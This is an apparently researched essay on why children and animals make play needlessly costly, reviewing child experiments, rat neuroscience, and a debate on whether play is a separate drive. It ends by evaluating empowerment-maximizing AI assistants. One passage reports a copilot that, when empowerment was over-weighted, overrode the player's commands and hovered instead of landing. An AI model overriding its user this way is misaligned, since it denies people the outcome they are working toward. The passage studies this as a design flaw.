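The researchers first showed 24 children, aged three to six, three stories on a laptop. Each story had two characters with the same job. To build a campfire, one picked up sticks from the ground while the other jumped for out-of-reach sticks in a tree. To fetch a key, one ran straight to a box and the other hopped towards it in a spiral. In a lift, one had pressed a single button and the other had pressed all fifteen. The experimenter explained that one character would do what they were supposed to and the other would play, and the children had to guess which was playing.

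Fourteen children chose the inefficient character all three times, nine chose that character twice, and one never did. The inefficient character therefore received 83 per cent of all answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But the experimenter's explanation nearly gave the answer away, since nobody is supposed to press every button in a lift. Chu and Schulz also acknowledge that the children might have picked the same characters if asked who was being naughty or silly. Children evidently connect wasted effort with play, but this result doesn't show that they waste effort when they play themselves.

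### Fetching pencils and stickers

The second experiment therefore tested what children do. It took place in two rooms, with 38 children aged four and five. In one room, a cup of pencils stood on a low desk, and more pencils hung on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump to reach them. In the other, a path of coloured dots and tape spiralled towards a box of stickers in the middle of the carpet.

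Each child fetched something from both rooms. In one room, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked the child to help. In the other, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested that the child play a game of trying to get the other item. Half the children fetched pencils to help and stickers as a game, and the other half did the reverse.

Of the 38 children, 31 took the easy way when helping, while 25 took a harder one when playing. The contrast was clearest with the stickers, where all 19 children who were helping went straight to the box, while 12 of the 19 who were playing followed the spiral or made the trip harder in some other way. With the pencils, 13 of 19 reached for the wall when playing and seven of 19 did when helping, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the first turn, 14 of the 19 children who played first took the hard way,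 compared with two of the 19 who helped first, so the children were not just reacting to the change of instructions.

Some children added costs that the researchers had not planned. One used a pencil to swat at another pencil. Six went round the spiral twice, and one walked it backwards. Another went round five times, and at one point took the stickers, put them back in the box and set off again.

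The stickers are the experiment's best evidence that children make efforts that serve neither control nor information. The box was in plain view, so the spiral could not help a child find it, and a child who kept to the path had fewer places to step than one who ignored it. But 13 of the 38 children played without any extra effort that the researchers could see, so needless effort is common in play but not essential to it.

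Chu and Schulz accept that their results could partly reflect what children take "play" or "game" to mean. They doubt this matters much, because the children had to make up their own rules on the spot. They also suspect that children told to do anything they liked would still have set themselves goals that took extra effort.

### Efficient within a rule

Children who took the hard way did not dawdle. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up, never straying sideways by more than the width of a hand. Of the 12 who did not go straight to the stickers, 11 stayed within a footstep of the spiral. Chu and Schulz call such behaviour "conditionally efficient", because it wastes no effort beyond the cost the child has chosen. If c(a) is the effort that a course of action a requires, the two cases are:

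helping: choose a to minimise c(a), among all actions that reach the goal

playing: choose a to minimise c(a), among all actions that reach the goal and obey the rule

Adding a rule can raise the lowest possible effort or leave it unchanged, but can never reduce it. Suppose the box is four steps away in a straight line and 20 steps away along the spiral. A helpful child should take four steps. A child whose rule is to stay on the path should take 20, and a child who moves about at random might take 50. The experiment distinguishes all three, which is useful because some researchers have suggested that play is valuable for its randomness.

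However, any behaviour is efficient under some rule, so a researcher who chooses the rule after watching the child can't be wrong. Option counting has the same problem with the state description. Chu and Schulz largely avoid it, because they laid out the spiral beforehand and a coder who did not know the hypothesis judged the paths. But the child who went round five times was not being efficient under the rule "stay on the path", which one round would have satisfied. It seems more natural to say that she liked going round and the stickers gave her a destination than to say that her rule was to go round five times.

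People also keep to a chosen course outside play. Chu reports another experiment in the same thesis, in which adults and children stuck with goals they had chosen even when easier alternatives were available. This tendency may explain why a child who has started along the spiral finishes it, but not why she started.

### Searching one drawer or twelve

Children may take more care to be quick when somebody else needs the pencil, so in two further experiments they wanted the object for themselves. In one, they needed a ball to roll down a toy ramp. The ball could be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in any of twelve drawers on the other. In the second, they needed a button that played music to make a toy robot dance. The button could be on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. It made sense to try the single drawer or the two-button toy first, because a child would either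 succeed quickly or soon know to try the other option.

The experimenter then proposed a game of hide-and-seek with whichever materials the child had not yet used, and asked whether the child wanted the smaller or the larger set. She ran the experiment with four- and five-year-olds, then repeated it with other four- and five-year-olds and with three-year-olds. The table also includes the results from the pencils and stickers for comparison.

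| Experiment | Children | Took the costly option for a practical purpose | Took the costly option in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 38, aged 4 and 5 | 7 (18%) | 25 (66%) |
| Searching | 40, aged 4 and 5 | 9 (23%) | 24 (60%) |
| Searching, repeated | 40, aged 4 and 5 | 10 (25%) | 30 (75%) |
| Searching, repeated | 29, aged 3 | 17 (59%) | 22 (76%) |

Most of the older children knew that the smaller place was easier to search. Before they began the game, the experimenter asked where they would look if they "really wanted" to find the ball or the music. About three-quarters named the smaller place, including most of those who had just chosen to play in the larger one. Of the three-year-olds, only 12 of 29 named the smaller place, and their choices hardly depended on whether they were playing. They may not have understood that more drawers mean more work. Chu and Schulz also suggest that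 three-year-olds may value efficiency less or play more, so that they turn even a practical task into a game.

The children again searched efficiently once they had chosen a toy. Of the 22 who played with the eight-button toy and did not find the music on their first press, 18 tried the buttons in order around the circle, including all eight three-year-olds.

These experiments are weaker evidence against the formulas than the spiral is. When the child needed the ball, looking in the single drawer gave one bit of information, because the ball was equally likely to be on either side. Looking in one of the twelve gave only 0.25 bits. But in hide-and-seek the child chose where to play, and this changes the amounts:

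| Hide-and-seek with | Information from the first try | Information from the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| One drawer | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Twelve drawers | 0.41 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Two buttons | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Eight buttons | 0.54 bits | 3 bits |

Hide-and-seek with one drawer leaves nothing to find out, because the ball can only be in that drawer. An agent that wanted as much information as possible from the whole game would choose the larger set both times, as most of the children did. An agent that wanted as many options as possible would also choose the twelve drawers, since it could open any of them. So the larger set is a disadvantage for a child who wants the ball, but not obviously for one who wants something to find out or to do.

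This reply creates a problem for a defender of curiosity. The ball's hiding place in each round is like the face of a thrown die, and a model that rewards finding out such facts would also keep the child throwing dice indefinitely. Rewarding learning progress avoids that problem, but it gives the child little reason to play hide-and-seek with drawers once she knows how to search them, and even the three-year-olds knew how to search the buttons.

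In *Fun isn't easy* (2025), Chu and colleagues had 124 children aged five to ten set up a throwing game either to win or to have fun, and the children chose harder options when the goal was fun. Throwing is play in both cases, so this result doesn't depend on how children understand the word "play". But a child who wants to win has good reason to make the throw as easy as possible, so the difference may come as much from the wish to win as from the wish for fun. A harder throw also leaves more room to improve, and players often prefer intermediate difficulty.

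### Free play on a grid of buttons

In all these experiments, an adult supplied the goal. Players had more freedom in *Explore, Exploit, Create* (Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues, 2021). In this study, 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight played with a grid of buttons without being told what to do. Pressing a button turned it blue and made one of several sounds, some more pleasant than others. The researchers expected players to explore first, then repeat what they liked, and finally invent goals such as making a symmetrical pattern, a symbol or a picture.

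Adults and children invented a wide variety of goals. They planned how to reach them and went to trouble to do so, although they received no reward for it. This fills a gap left by the games that Davidson and colleagues collected, which people had invented at a researcher's request.

The grid has eight rows of eight buttons. If a second press turns a button off again, a player can always change any one of the 64 buttons next, so her empowerment one step ahead is six bits whether the grid shows a heart or a random scatter. Since the heart gives her no more control than the scatter, empowerment can't explain why she would go to the trouble of drawing it.

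Curiosity explains the early presses better than the later ones. A player who wanted to know which sound each button makes would press every button once. A player drawing a heart ignores most of the buttons and may press some she has already heard again to correct the drawing. She might still learn something about drawing on a grid, or be curious how the heart will look.

Diggs-Galligan and colleagues published only an abstract, which doesn't report how many players invented goals or when they started. The study is much better evidence about adults than about children, because it included only 19 children across a wide range of ages. It shows that people will invent goals unprompted where there is hardly anything else to do, but they may do so less readily in a room full of toys.

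### Practice for losing control

All this effort may still be useful later. In 2001, the biologist Marek Špinka and colleagues proposed that play is training for the unexpected. According to *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, the theory holds that animals at play put themselves into awkward and disruptive situations and learn to get out of them. A young animal that throws itself off balance will then recover better when it slips while fleeing. Under this theory, the sceptics' best example is evidence that play has a function, because an animal can't practise regaining control unless it first gives some up.

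This explains some of the children's extra effort well. A child who jumps for a pencil or walks backwards may lose her balance and have to recover it. Chu and Schulz also mention that the handicaps other animals adopt are closely tied to how their species moves, which fits this explanation. But it hardly explains the spiral, because the children could see the whole path before they set off and nothing on it was likely to surprise them. Hide-and-seek has an uncertain result, but a child who opens an empty drawer has only mild disappointment to recover from. Drawing a heart on a grid of buttons is even less risky.

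The theory does better with play fighting, in which animals often give up an advantage so that the fight can continue. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* reports that males deprived of play became more aggressive. If young rats wrestled only to practise the moves of real fights, one would expect deprived rats to fight less as adults. The researchers suggest that play gives rats experience in watching a partner, reading its signals and adjusting to keep the bout going. An animal that always pressed its advantage would get little of this experience, so it could gain more than it loses by sometimes letting its partner win.

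Evidence from rats also suggests that play makes animals more flexible. Rats raised alone are slow to change their behaviour when the rewarded choice in a task changes. Isolation deprives them of all company as well as play, but an hour of social play a day partly restored their flexibility. That hour also included company, so the result only partly separates the effect of play from that of company. However, kittens raised without toys hunt as well in adulthood as those raised with them, and how much a young meerkat plays does not predict how well it will later hunt or defend territory.

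### Harder games as better lessons

A simpler defence is that a harder game teaches more. The Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (2026) describes a study of five- to seven-year-olds in which success at hard tasks encouraged them to attempt further challenges much more than success at easy tasks did. We would expect this if children want to get better at things, but also if they enjoy feeling capable.

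The defence is convincing for the jump and the harder throw, because a child could easily fail at either and improve with practice. It is much less convincing for the spiral. Nearly every child who took it stayed within a footstep of the path on the first attempt, so they had little left to learn about walking along a line, especially the child on her fifth round. She might still have been refining her balance, like the child on the slide, but nobody measured whether she was.

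### Inventing problems

Chu and Schulz favour the reply that arbitrary goals lead people to try things they would otherwise have ignored. Learning is then no longer the motive, but play still has a long-run benefit. On this view, the child's change to what counts as success matters, and the cost itself is unimportant.

The researchers suggest some ways to test this. They predict that children would run faster down a hallway for 30 worthless "balloop points" than for a part that a toy needs to work. They also predict that children asked to put pencils away would rather use a box with a hole in the bottom. Neither choice makes the child's task harder in the way a spiral does. If the predictions are right, an account based on challenge would be too narrow.

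The idea that players invent problems can explain more of the costs than the other replies can, including the pictures on the grid and the pencil that became a tool for getting another pencil. But it has difficulty explaining repetition. A child who walks round the spiral for the first time may be solving a small problem she set herself, but by the fifth time she is solving the same problem again and probably needs no new plan. The spiral also requires more walking than thinking. If play is useful because it leads to new ideas, children should prefer obstacles that make them think to obstacles that only take longer, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

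### What a long-run test would have to measure

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that players do whatever brings the most reward, control or information in the next few moments. A child who wanted only the stickers would have walked straight to them. The experiments are much weaker evidence against the idea that play is beneficial over a lifetime, because nobody tested the children again a year later.

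*The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) models a young animal that can forage, play or rest at each stage of growing up. Playing improves some ability it will need as an adult, such as escaping predators, finding food or reproducing. Mallpress and Špinka find the animal's best policy by stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the period, choosing at each stage the behaviour with the best expected outcome over the rest of the animal's life. Under a variety of conditions, the animal should play even though playing uses more energy than foraging and is worse practice. So play that wastes energy in the short term isn't necessarily useless. But the model assumes that play improves an ability, which an experiment would need to establish.

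Existing experiments with children are too short to show whether the benefits of play last. According to *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, eight weeks of pretend play, seven weeks of role play and even a single nine-minute session of physical play helped children switch between rules for sorting cards. Two other programmes, lasting five and six weeks, had no such effect. The researchers who found an improvement tested the children at the end of the programme but not later.

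A better test would follow children for at least a year and record both how long they play and the obstacles they set themselves. It would also have to measure their abilities at the start, since inventive children may both play more inventively and do better later. One group could play with a set of materials however they liked. Each child in a second group would get the same materials and the rules that a child in the first group had made up. A third group would spend the same time practising the most efficient way to do each task. The second group would face the same difficulties as the first without having invented them.

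The later tests should differ from anything the children had practised, and each reply predicts a different result. If play is training for the unexpected, both groups that faced obstacles should recover better than the third group when a floor wobbles or a tool breaks halfway through a job. If harder games teach skills better, those two groups should do better at the skills their obstacles exercised, such as jumping or aiming. If the benefit comes from inventing problems, the children who made up their own rules should think of more workable plans for an unfamiliar task than the children who only followed them.

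## Whether the urge to play is a separate drive

Even if play builds abilities that matter years later, an animal needs an immediate motive to play. Steven Byrnes thinks evolution gave animals an innate drive to play. Jacob Cannell, who traces nearly all human motives to empowerment, disagrees and thinks general drives for information and options are enough to produce play. A formula for curiosity or empowerment could describe what a playing animal seeks if Cannell is right, but could explain at most why the drive to play evolved if Byrnes is.

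### Three explanations of a useful habit

Cannell had earlier told Byrnes that his thesis about fun concerned evolution. But in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, an essay by Byrnes that includes Cannell's replies, Cannell calls fun "probably an emergent consequence of value-of-information and optionality", which is also a claim about how the brain works.

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes listed three reasons why most people might do something that increases their empowerment.

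1. They have an innate drive to do it, as with breathing.
2. They have learned from experience that it leads to good things, as with checking the weather forecast before going out.
3. They have worked out that it will lead to good things, or learned this from other people. Most people who avoid prison have never been there.

Byrnes thinks the urge to play is innate, like breathing. If the benefit of play fighting comes in adulthood, a puppy can't discover it by trial and error, and is unlikely to have reasoned that it should practise. Young animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight. Byrnes also cites evidence that rats still play after surgeons have removed the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and that people laugh involuntarily when they have fun, as some other animals do in their own way.

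Cannell answered that the purpose of a drive for empowerment is to deal with distant benefits. He gave the example of his own dog and cat. At first the cat attacked about as often as the dog did, but it learned that it nearly always lost and ended up underneath, where it could do very little. It now runs for the table. Cannell thought only the animals' restraint, such as the cat not fully extending its claws, needed a more specific explanation, perhaps something like empathy.

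This explains the cat's tactics better than its willingness to play. Byrnes replied that two animals relaxing in the same room could ignore each other. He also argued that a drive for options can only move an animal towards things it already treats as opening options. Newborn bats flap their wings long before they can fly, and human babies practise grasping, but neither can know which movement will be useful. Cannell answered that a general drive to control one's body would produce flapping in a bat and flailing in a baby, because their arms differ. Byrnes admitted that he had not checked whether bats raised alone also flap.

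Cannell's general drives are innate, so both men trace play to something inborn. They disagree about whether any inborn drive is specific to play. The most useful evidence therefore comes from animals that have had little chance to learn what play leads to.

### Rats without playmates and rats without a cortex

In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp kept some rats alone from the age of 15 days, about when play fighting begins, and left others with their littermates, with or without their mother. When they later paired rats raised the same way, the isolated ones played rough-and-tumble as often as the rest. Ikemoto and Panksepp concluded that the motivation to play depends little on earlier learning.

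Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the whole cortex from some newborn rats and only the frontal or parietal part from others. They counted pins, in which one rat stands over another lying on its back. Pairs without a cortex pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs, and for less time. But their play looked essentially normal and was just as vigorous, and the researchers found no difference in how these rats invited others to play. When rats without a cortex played with intact rats, the difference in pins disappeared.

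*The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats* (Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw, 1992) attributes the missing pins to a change in how the rats defend themselves, not to a weaker urge to play. Young rats without a cortex attacked and defended as often as intact ones, but they defended themselves like adults. An intact juvenile usually rolls onto its back when a partner goes for its nape, which leads to a pin. The operated rats more often used defences that kept them off their backs.

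Other researchers removed smaller brain areas. *The modulation of play fighting in rats* reports the effects of losing the motor cortex. *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain* (Pellis, Pellis and Bell, 2010) reviews work on the orbital frontal cortex, which helps an animal respond to social signals.

| Area removed or damaged | What survived | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | Frequency of attack and defence | Half as many pins between operated rats, and adult-like defence in juveniles |
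| Parietal cortex | Contact with the partner's back | 65% fewer pins |
| Frontal cortex | Number of pins | Shorter pins between operated rats |
| Motor cortex | Adjusting defence to the partner | No change of defence with age |
| Orbital frontal cortex | Normal changes in play with age | No adjustment to the partner's identity |

A rat without a cortex is unlikely to have reasoned out the benefits of play, but it could still learn from reward, because parts of the brain beneath the cortex support this learning too. The isolated rats had little opportunity to learn that wrestling is worthwhile, yet they still wrestled. Together, the experiments make a drive specific to play the simplest explanation of why rats play, though no rat was both isolated and without a cortex. A rat with an inborn tendency to pounce on another young rat's nape would not need to estimate how many options a wrestling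 match offers, as a general drive would require.

Cannell replies that mammals with small brains depend less on the cortex, so a rat can do a great deal without it, whereas people have to learn nearly everything. This is a good reason not to assume that children's play works the same way, but it does not explain the rats' play.

### Laughter and the midbrain

Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, looked for the source of play beneath the cortex, in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps control attack, escape and vocalization. They tickled young rats and let them chase a human hand. Rats respond to both with calls at around 50 kHz, which are too high for people to hear and which researchers often compare to laughter.

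When Gloveli and colleagues injected a drug that silenced the region, four rats chased the hand less and called less when tickled. When they used light to switch off only its lateral columns, three rats spent less time playing with other rats. Sixteen of the cells they recorded responded strongly to both chasing and tickling, although the two involve very different movements and sensations. These cells fired less during tickling on a high, brightly lit platform, which makes rats anxious. This fits Burghardt's observation that animals play when they are free of serious stress.

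The experiments used very few rats, and silencing a region with so many functions could disrupt play indirectly. *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior* reports that normal play in young rats also depends on a pathway in the forebrain, probably as part of a larger reward circuit. In their review *Play fighting revisited*, Pellis, Pellis and Ham (2024) write that the brain areas identified so far serve friendly social behaviour in general. They think researchers may eventually find a distinctive pattern of activity for play. A separate drive could also exist without its own region, if the same areas worked together differently during play.

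Laughter is weaker evidence for Byrnes than he suggests, although it is certainly not just a learned habit. *The integrated brain network that controls respiration* describes the periaqueductal gray as a centre for human laughter, which doesn't rely on the cortical area that produces speech. But an innate reaction can have a learned cause. People laugh at puns, which they can understand only after years of learning a language. So a general drive could make an activity fun, and an innate mechanism could then make the person laugh. Rats' calls also have a use during play. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* cites an experiment in which pairs of rats that could not call made only about half as many playful attacks.

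### Letting the other rat up

Rough-and-tumble play is hard to explain with any measure of control, because players often give control away. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022) observe in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* that a player with the advantage may voluntarily give it up so that the defender can become the attacker.

A rat on top of another usually keeps its hind feet on the ground, but juveniles often climb onto their squirming partner with all four feet, which makes them unsteady. The rat underneath then succeeds in over 70 per cent of its counterattacks, compared with about 30 per cent when its partner has a firm footing. Degus, which are South American rodents, also give up an advantage in play. A degu that kicks its partner off balance usually waits for the other to recover, whereas in a serious fight it rushes in to bite.

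Winning alone also doesn't keep a player interested. When researchers paired rats with drugged, unresponsive partners, the rats at first attacked their partners' undefended napes, but did so less and less. Warthogs compete to strike each other's shoulders, yet in more than 80 per cent of playful attacks on a sitting partner, they pushed at its face until it stood up and wrestled. Researchers have found that one playmate often wins more than the other, though biologists once thought each won about half the time. Completely one-sided relationships tend not to last.

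Now compare this with empowerment, treating the rat's two stances as actions and the success of the counterattack as the outcome. If the chance of success is 30 per cent with one stance and 70 per cent with the other, the rat on top can have at most

1 − H(0.3) = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits

of influence over the counterattack. It has this influence because it can choose either stance, so empowerment gives it no reason to choose the unsteady one. If a rat on top also has more possible moves than a rat underneath, empowerment gives it a reason to stay steady. Suspense doesn't explain the choice either, because a 30 per cent chance and a 70 per cent chance are equally uncertain, at 0.88 bits each.

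A defender of the empowerment account could argue that letting a partner win occasionally keeps a rat's options open in the longer term, because a partner that always loses may leave, and a rat without a partner has fewer things to do. This may be why evolution favoured fair play, but it is doubtful that the rats calculate it. Pellis and his co-authors report in their 2024 review that rats without a cortex reverse roles in the same proportion of play fights as intact rats, so the restraint that Cannell attributed to empathy may not require anything so sophisticated either.

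### Counting the control of two players

Perhaps the mistake is to measure only one player's control. The table compares two ways of measuring both players' control, using invented numbers for a strong rat and a weak one. The first adds the two rats' empowerment, based on how many positions each could move its own body into. The second measures how much each rat's actions can affect the other and takes the smaller amount.

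| Situation | Positions open to the strong and weak rat | Empowerment added together | Influence of the strong and weak rat on each other | Smaller influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hold | 8 and 1 | 3 bits | 2 bits and 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Loose hold | 4 and 4 | 4 bits | 1 bit and 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Standing apart | 8 and 8 | 6 bits | 0 bits and 0 bits | 0 bits |

The strong rat's empowerment is three bits with a firm hold and two with a loose one, so maximizing its own empowerment gives it no reason to loosen its grip. Adding the weak rat's empowerment gives it a reason, but the total is higher still when the rats stand apart, so two agents maximizing that total would keep their distance and never wrestle.

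Taking the smaller influence works better because it favours a match in which each rat can affect the other. It would also explain why an unresponsive partner is dull. But two evenly matched enemies in a serious fight could have just as much influence on each other. Play differs because a rat with the upper hand helps restore the balance, while an enemy would press its advantage. A designer could reward restoring the balance, but the formula would then assume fair play instead of explaining it through control.

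### Pretending

Pretend play depends on a situation that exists only because the players act as if it did. Most of the robot models cover only one part of this, the ability to consider situations that are not real. A robot that plans by simulating what would happen if it moved a block does this to choose a real action. A child who talks into a block as though it were a telephone acts within the imagined situation while keeping track of the real one, so the child isn't puzzled when nobody answers.

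A designer could add "this block is a telephone" to the state description, and an autotelic agent could then set itself goals that involve making a call. This would not explain why the child wanted a telephone or how her friend came to share the idea. Option counting would not explain it either, because it would score pretending that the block was a shoe just as highly. Cloos and colleagues' agents pretended, although no formula rewarded them for it.

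### Building an ability without aiming at it

Evolution can favour a drive because of its effects even if the animal never seeks them. For example, a young rat may want only to reach a struggling partner's nape, while the struggle prepares the rat for adult life.

Studies of rats support such a function. Young rats that live with an adult female have company but hardly any play, because adults rarely play with them. As adults, these rats show lasting deficits that do not appear in rats that lived alone except for an hour a day with another juvenile. Pellis and Bell's review also describes lasting effects on the brain. Rats need to play fight with at least one peer for normal pruning of connections in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps them coordinate their movements with a partner's.

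Byrnes assumed that play fighting trains animals for real fighting, which is probably wrong, at least in rats. Rats at play go for the nape, but in serious fights they bite the flanks, lower back and face. *Play fighting and the development of the social brain* concludes that play does not train particular movements, and that its benefits depend on using the skills that keep a match reciprocal, which are also useful outside play. Ferreira (2026), in *Early-age social play influences rat cognition*, similarly reports that the long-term benefits depend on both how much rats play and how they regulate and return each other's play.

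Rats without a cortex give unusually clear evidence that the motive for play can be separate from its function. They attack their playmates as often as intact rats do, even though they have no prefrontal cortex for play to shape. Their motive to play therefore can't depend on that benefit.

So the urge to play could have evolved because it left animals able to do more, as Cannell says, and still be a drive of its own, as Byrnes says. But Byrnes doubts that empowerment adds much even to the evolutionary explanation. He argues that the fear of heights can be called an approximation to empowerment, but that it is clearer to say the fear stops animals from falling off cliffs. Empowerment would be more than a label only if it let us predict something we couldn't predict from the particular benefits, such as which kinds of play a species will evolve.

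There may also be several drives to play. Pellis and his co-authors argue in the 2024 review that different kinds of play evolved separately. Some octopuses play with objects but apparently not with one another, while some wasps and spiders play socially but observers have not noticed them playing with objects. Even when a species has two kinds of play fighting, one based on aggression and one on courtship, the animals usually finish a bout of one before starting the other.

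Cannell's general drives are a more plausible explanation for the games that people invent. As he points out, the brainstem has no room for a separate reward for everything people learn to do. Children may have evolved an urge to wrestle, but they can't have evolved one for throwing soft toys into a laundry basket.

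## Whether a measure that explains play also values it

If Cannell is right that players choose among the games people invent as if they wanted as many options as possible, empowerment could predict which game a group of friends will pick. But the number of options might still not measure how good the game was for them. Similarly, people choose food roughly as if they wanted calories, because evolution gave them a taste for sugar and fat, but they don't judge a birthday dinner by its calories.

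Explaining play by the options it gives players doesn't establish how valuable it is, even if players consciously want those options. Most people who want options want to use some of them, and empowerment measures only which options are available. This hardly matters for a theory of animal behaviour, which can explain why rats wrestle without assessing how good wrestling is. It matters when engineers build a machine to increase somebody's options, because the machine will act as though that person had nothing else to gain.

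### Assistants that keep a person's options open

A robot that helps people usually has to guess what they want, and a wrong guess can make it a nuisance. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed rewarding the robot for increasing a person's control over her surroundings, whatever she intends to do with it:

R = R_original + c × E_human

Here R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c sets how much it counts.

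In the first test, four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person on a grid, and only the assistant could move them. An assistant that chose between two possible goals, both wrong, got the person to the real goal in 55 per cent of trials and sometimes put a block on top of that goal. The assistant rewarded for empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the other assistant's options included the real goal.

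The second test used a real game, Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people played it with a software copilot that could change their commands. Empowerment took too long to calculate, so Du and colleagues instead rewarded the copilot for the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random simulated continuations. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this reward and 17 per cent without it. They answered survey questions about control, help and which copilot they preferred, but not about whether the game was more fun. A beginner may well enjoy easier landings, but somebody who likes the difficulty may not.

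When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps the most options open, because the craft can still go almost anywhere, but the player wants to land. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell replies that the game is too short for us to learn much from it about real life. An astronaut with limited fuel and years of work ahead would keep more options by landing. But the player wants to land even though the game then ends and leaves her no further options.

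Game designers have used the same idea for computer-controlled companions. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes companions that try to maximise the player's empowerment, for instance by shooting enemies that threaten her. It does not settle how well a player's empowerment predicts her experience of the game.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated surroundings. Their assistant maximises what they call effective empowerment, the expected value of

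Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the state she is in, s⁺ is a state some time later, and γ is a number below one that gives later moments less weight. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this formula measures the influence of what the person actually does.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the reward people receive on average. The proof assumes that the things people might want are spread evenly over all possible states. The minimum therefore applies only to the average over everything people might want, and somebody who wants one particular kind of evening could receive less.

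Myers and colleagues tested their method on grids with up to ten obstacles and in Overcooked, a video game about preparing dishes in a shared kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant's team scored 91 on average, compared with 69 for a team whose assistant acted at random. A program played the person's part in every test. The researchers also warn that a person's goal may reduce their options. For example, a family with a new baby has fewer choices of holiday, but the researchers do not want an assistant to stop people from having children.

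### Language models and newer measures

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. They cut a finished program at a random point and used a language model to find the longest continuation that was still fairly predictable. They then trained the assistant to suggest that continuation and stop. They reasoned that predictable code reveals little about where the program is going, so the programmer can leave it to the assistant and still make the real decisions.

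Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length, and 78 per cent said they would most enjoy using the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted a larger share of them. But the question was about enjoying the tool, and the researchers had assigned the programming problems.

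The method would be a poor guide to helping people play, because predictable actions are not always chores. Someone knitting a familiar pattern may enjoy making thousands of predictable stitches, and an assistant that took these over would leave her only the choice of the next pattern.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests making empowerment part of how developers train general-purpose assistants. Developers commonly use preference models, which predict what answers people will like, but the paper warns that people's ratings may mainly reflect how satisfied they are at the time and miss later effects on their ability to run their own lives. This is a sensible worry about a chatbot that makes people's decisions for them. But how people feel while playing a game is much of what makes it good, so for games the ratings may be the better guide. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*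 (2025), which measures how much influence the agents themselves have, also recommends using empowerment alongside other measures.

Helping one person can also take options from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, the user it served and a bystander on randomly generated grids. The bystander lost empowerment on 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The simulated people were only trying to reach squares, but the same could happen in a card game, where giving one player more control over the result leaves the others with less.

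Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals a person can reach instead of the states. With the settings they favour, her power in a state s is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)²

where C_g(s) is the chance that she would reach goal g if she tried, reduced if it would take long. If she can be sure of reaching any of eight goals at once, she has three bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, she has one. A robot using this formula would not bury her in choices, because people make more mistakes with a very long menu. Heitzig and Potham derived this and other predictions mathematically and have not yet tried the formula with people.

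*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example in which a person has more empowerment when she can reach none of her goals. She has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven useless switches, and another lets her reach any goal but freezes the switches. In the paper's calculation, she has 9 bits of empowerment with the first robot and only 3.70 with the second.

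Two of these projects used games, but they scored landings and dishes. None of the projects offered people a choice between work and leisure, or measured whether the assistant improved their free time. Predictions about what an option-counting assistant would do about play must therefore be inferred mostly from its formula.

### An evening of cards

A woman can spend Thursday evening playing whist with three friends or attending a course on bicycle repair. Suppose that at the start of the evening she has 32 things she could do the following week, which gives her 5 bits of empowerment. The course adds eight more things, such as replacing her brakes. While she is still learning whist, an evening of it improves her memory enough to add two things.

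| How she spends the evening | Things she can do next week | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle course | 40 | 5.32 bits |
| Whist, while she is still learning | 34 | 5.09 bits |
| Half an hour of memory drills | 34 | 5.09 bits |
| Whist, after twenty years of playing | 32 | 5.00 bits |

A woman might choose between an evening course and whist with friends she has played with for twenty years. If she scores the evening by the options she has at the end of it, the course wins whenever it teaches her more than whist does. She has nothing left to learn from whist, so an evening of it scores the same as an evening of doing nothing, even though she may enjoy it more than ever.

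The drill is a harder case for the measure because it applies even while the game is still useful. If an evening of whist were good only because it improved a player's memory, she should swap it for a drill that did the same in half an hour and save most of the evening. But very few players would accept this swap, and those who refused would not be confused about how memory works. Something about the game must be good apart from the ability it builds. The argument doesn't establish what that is, but it could be the company, the fun, or the struggle that a striving player wants.

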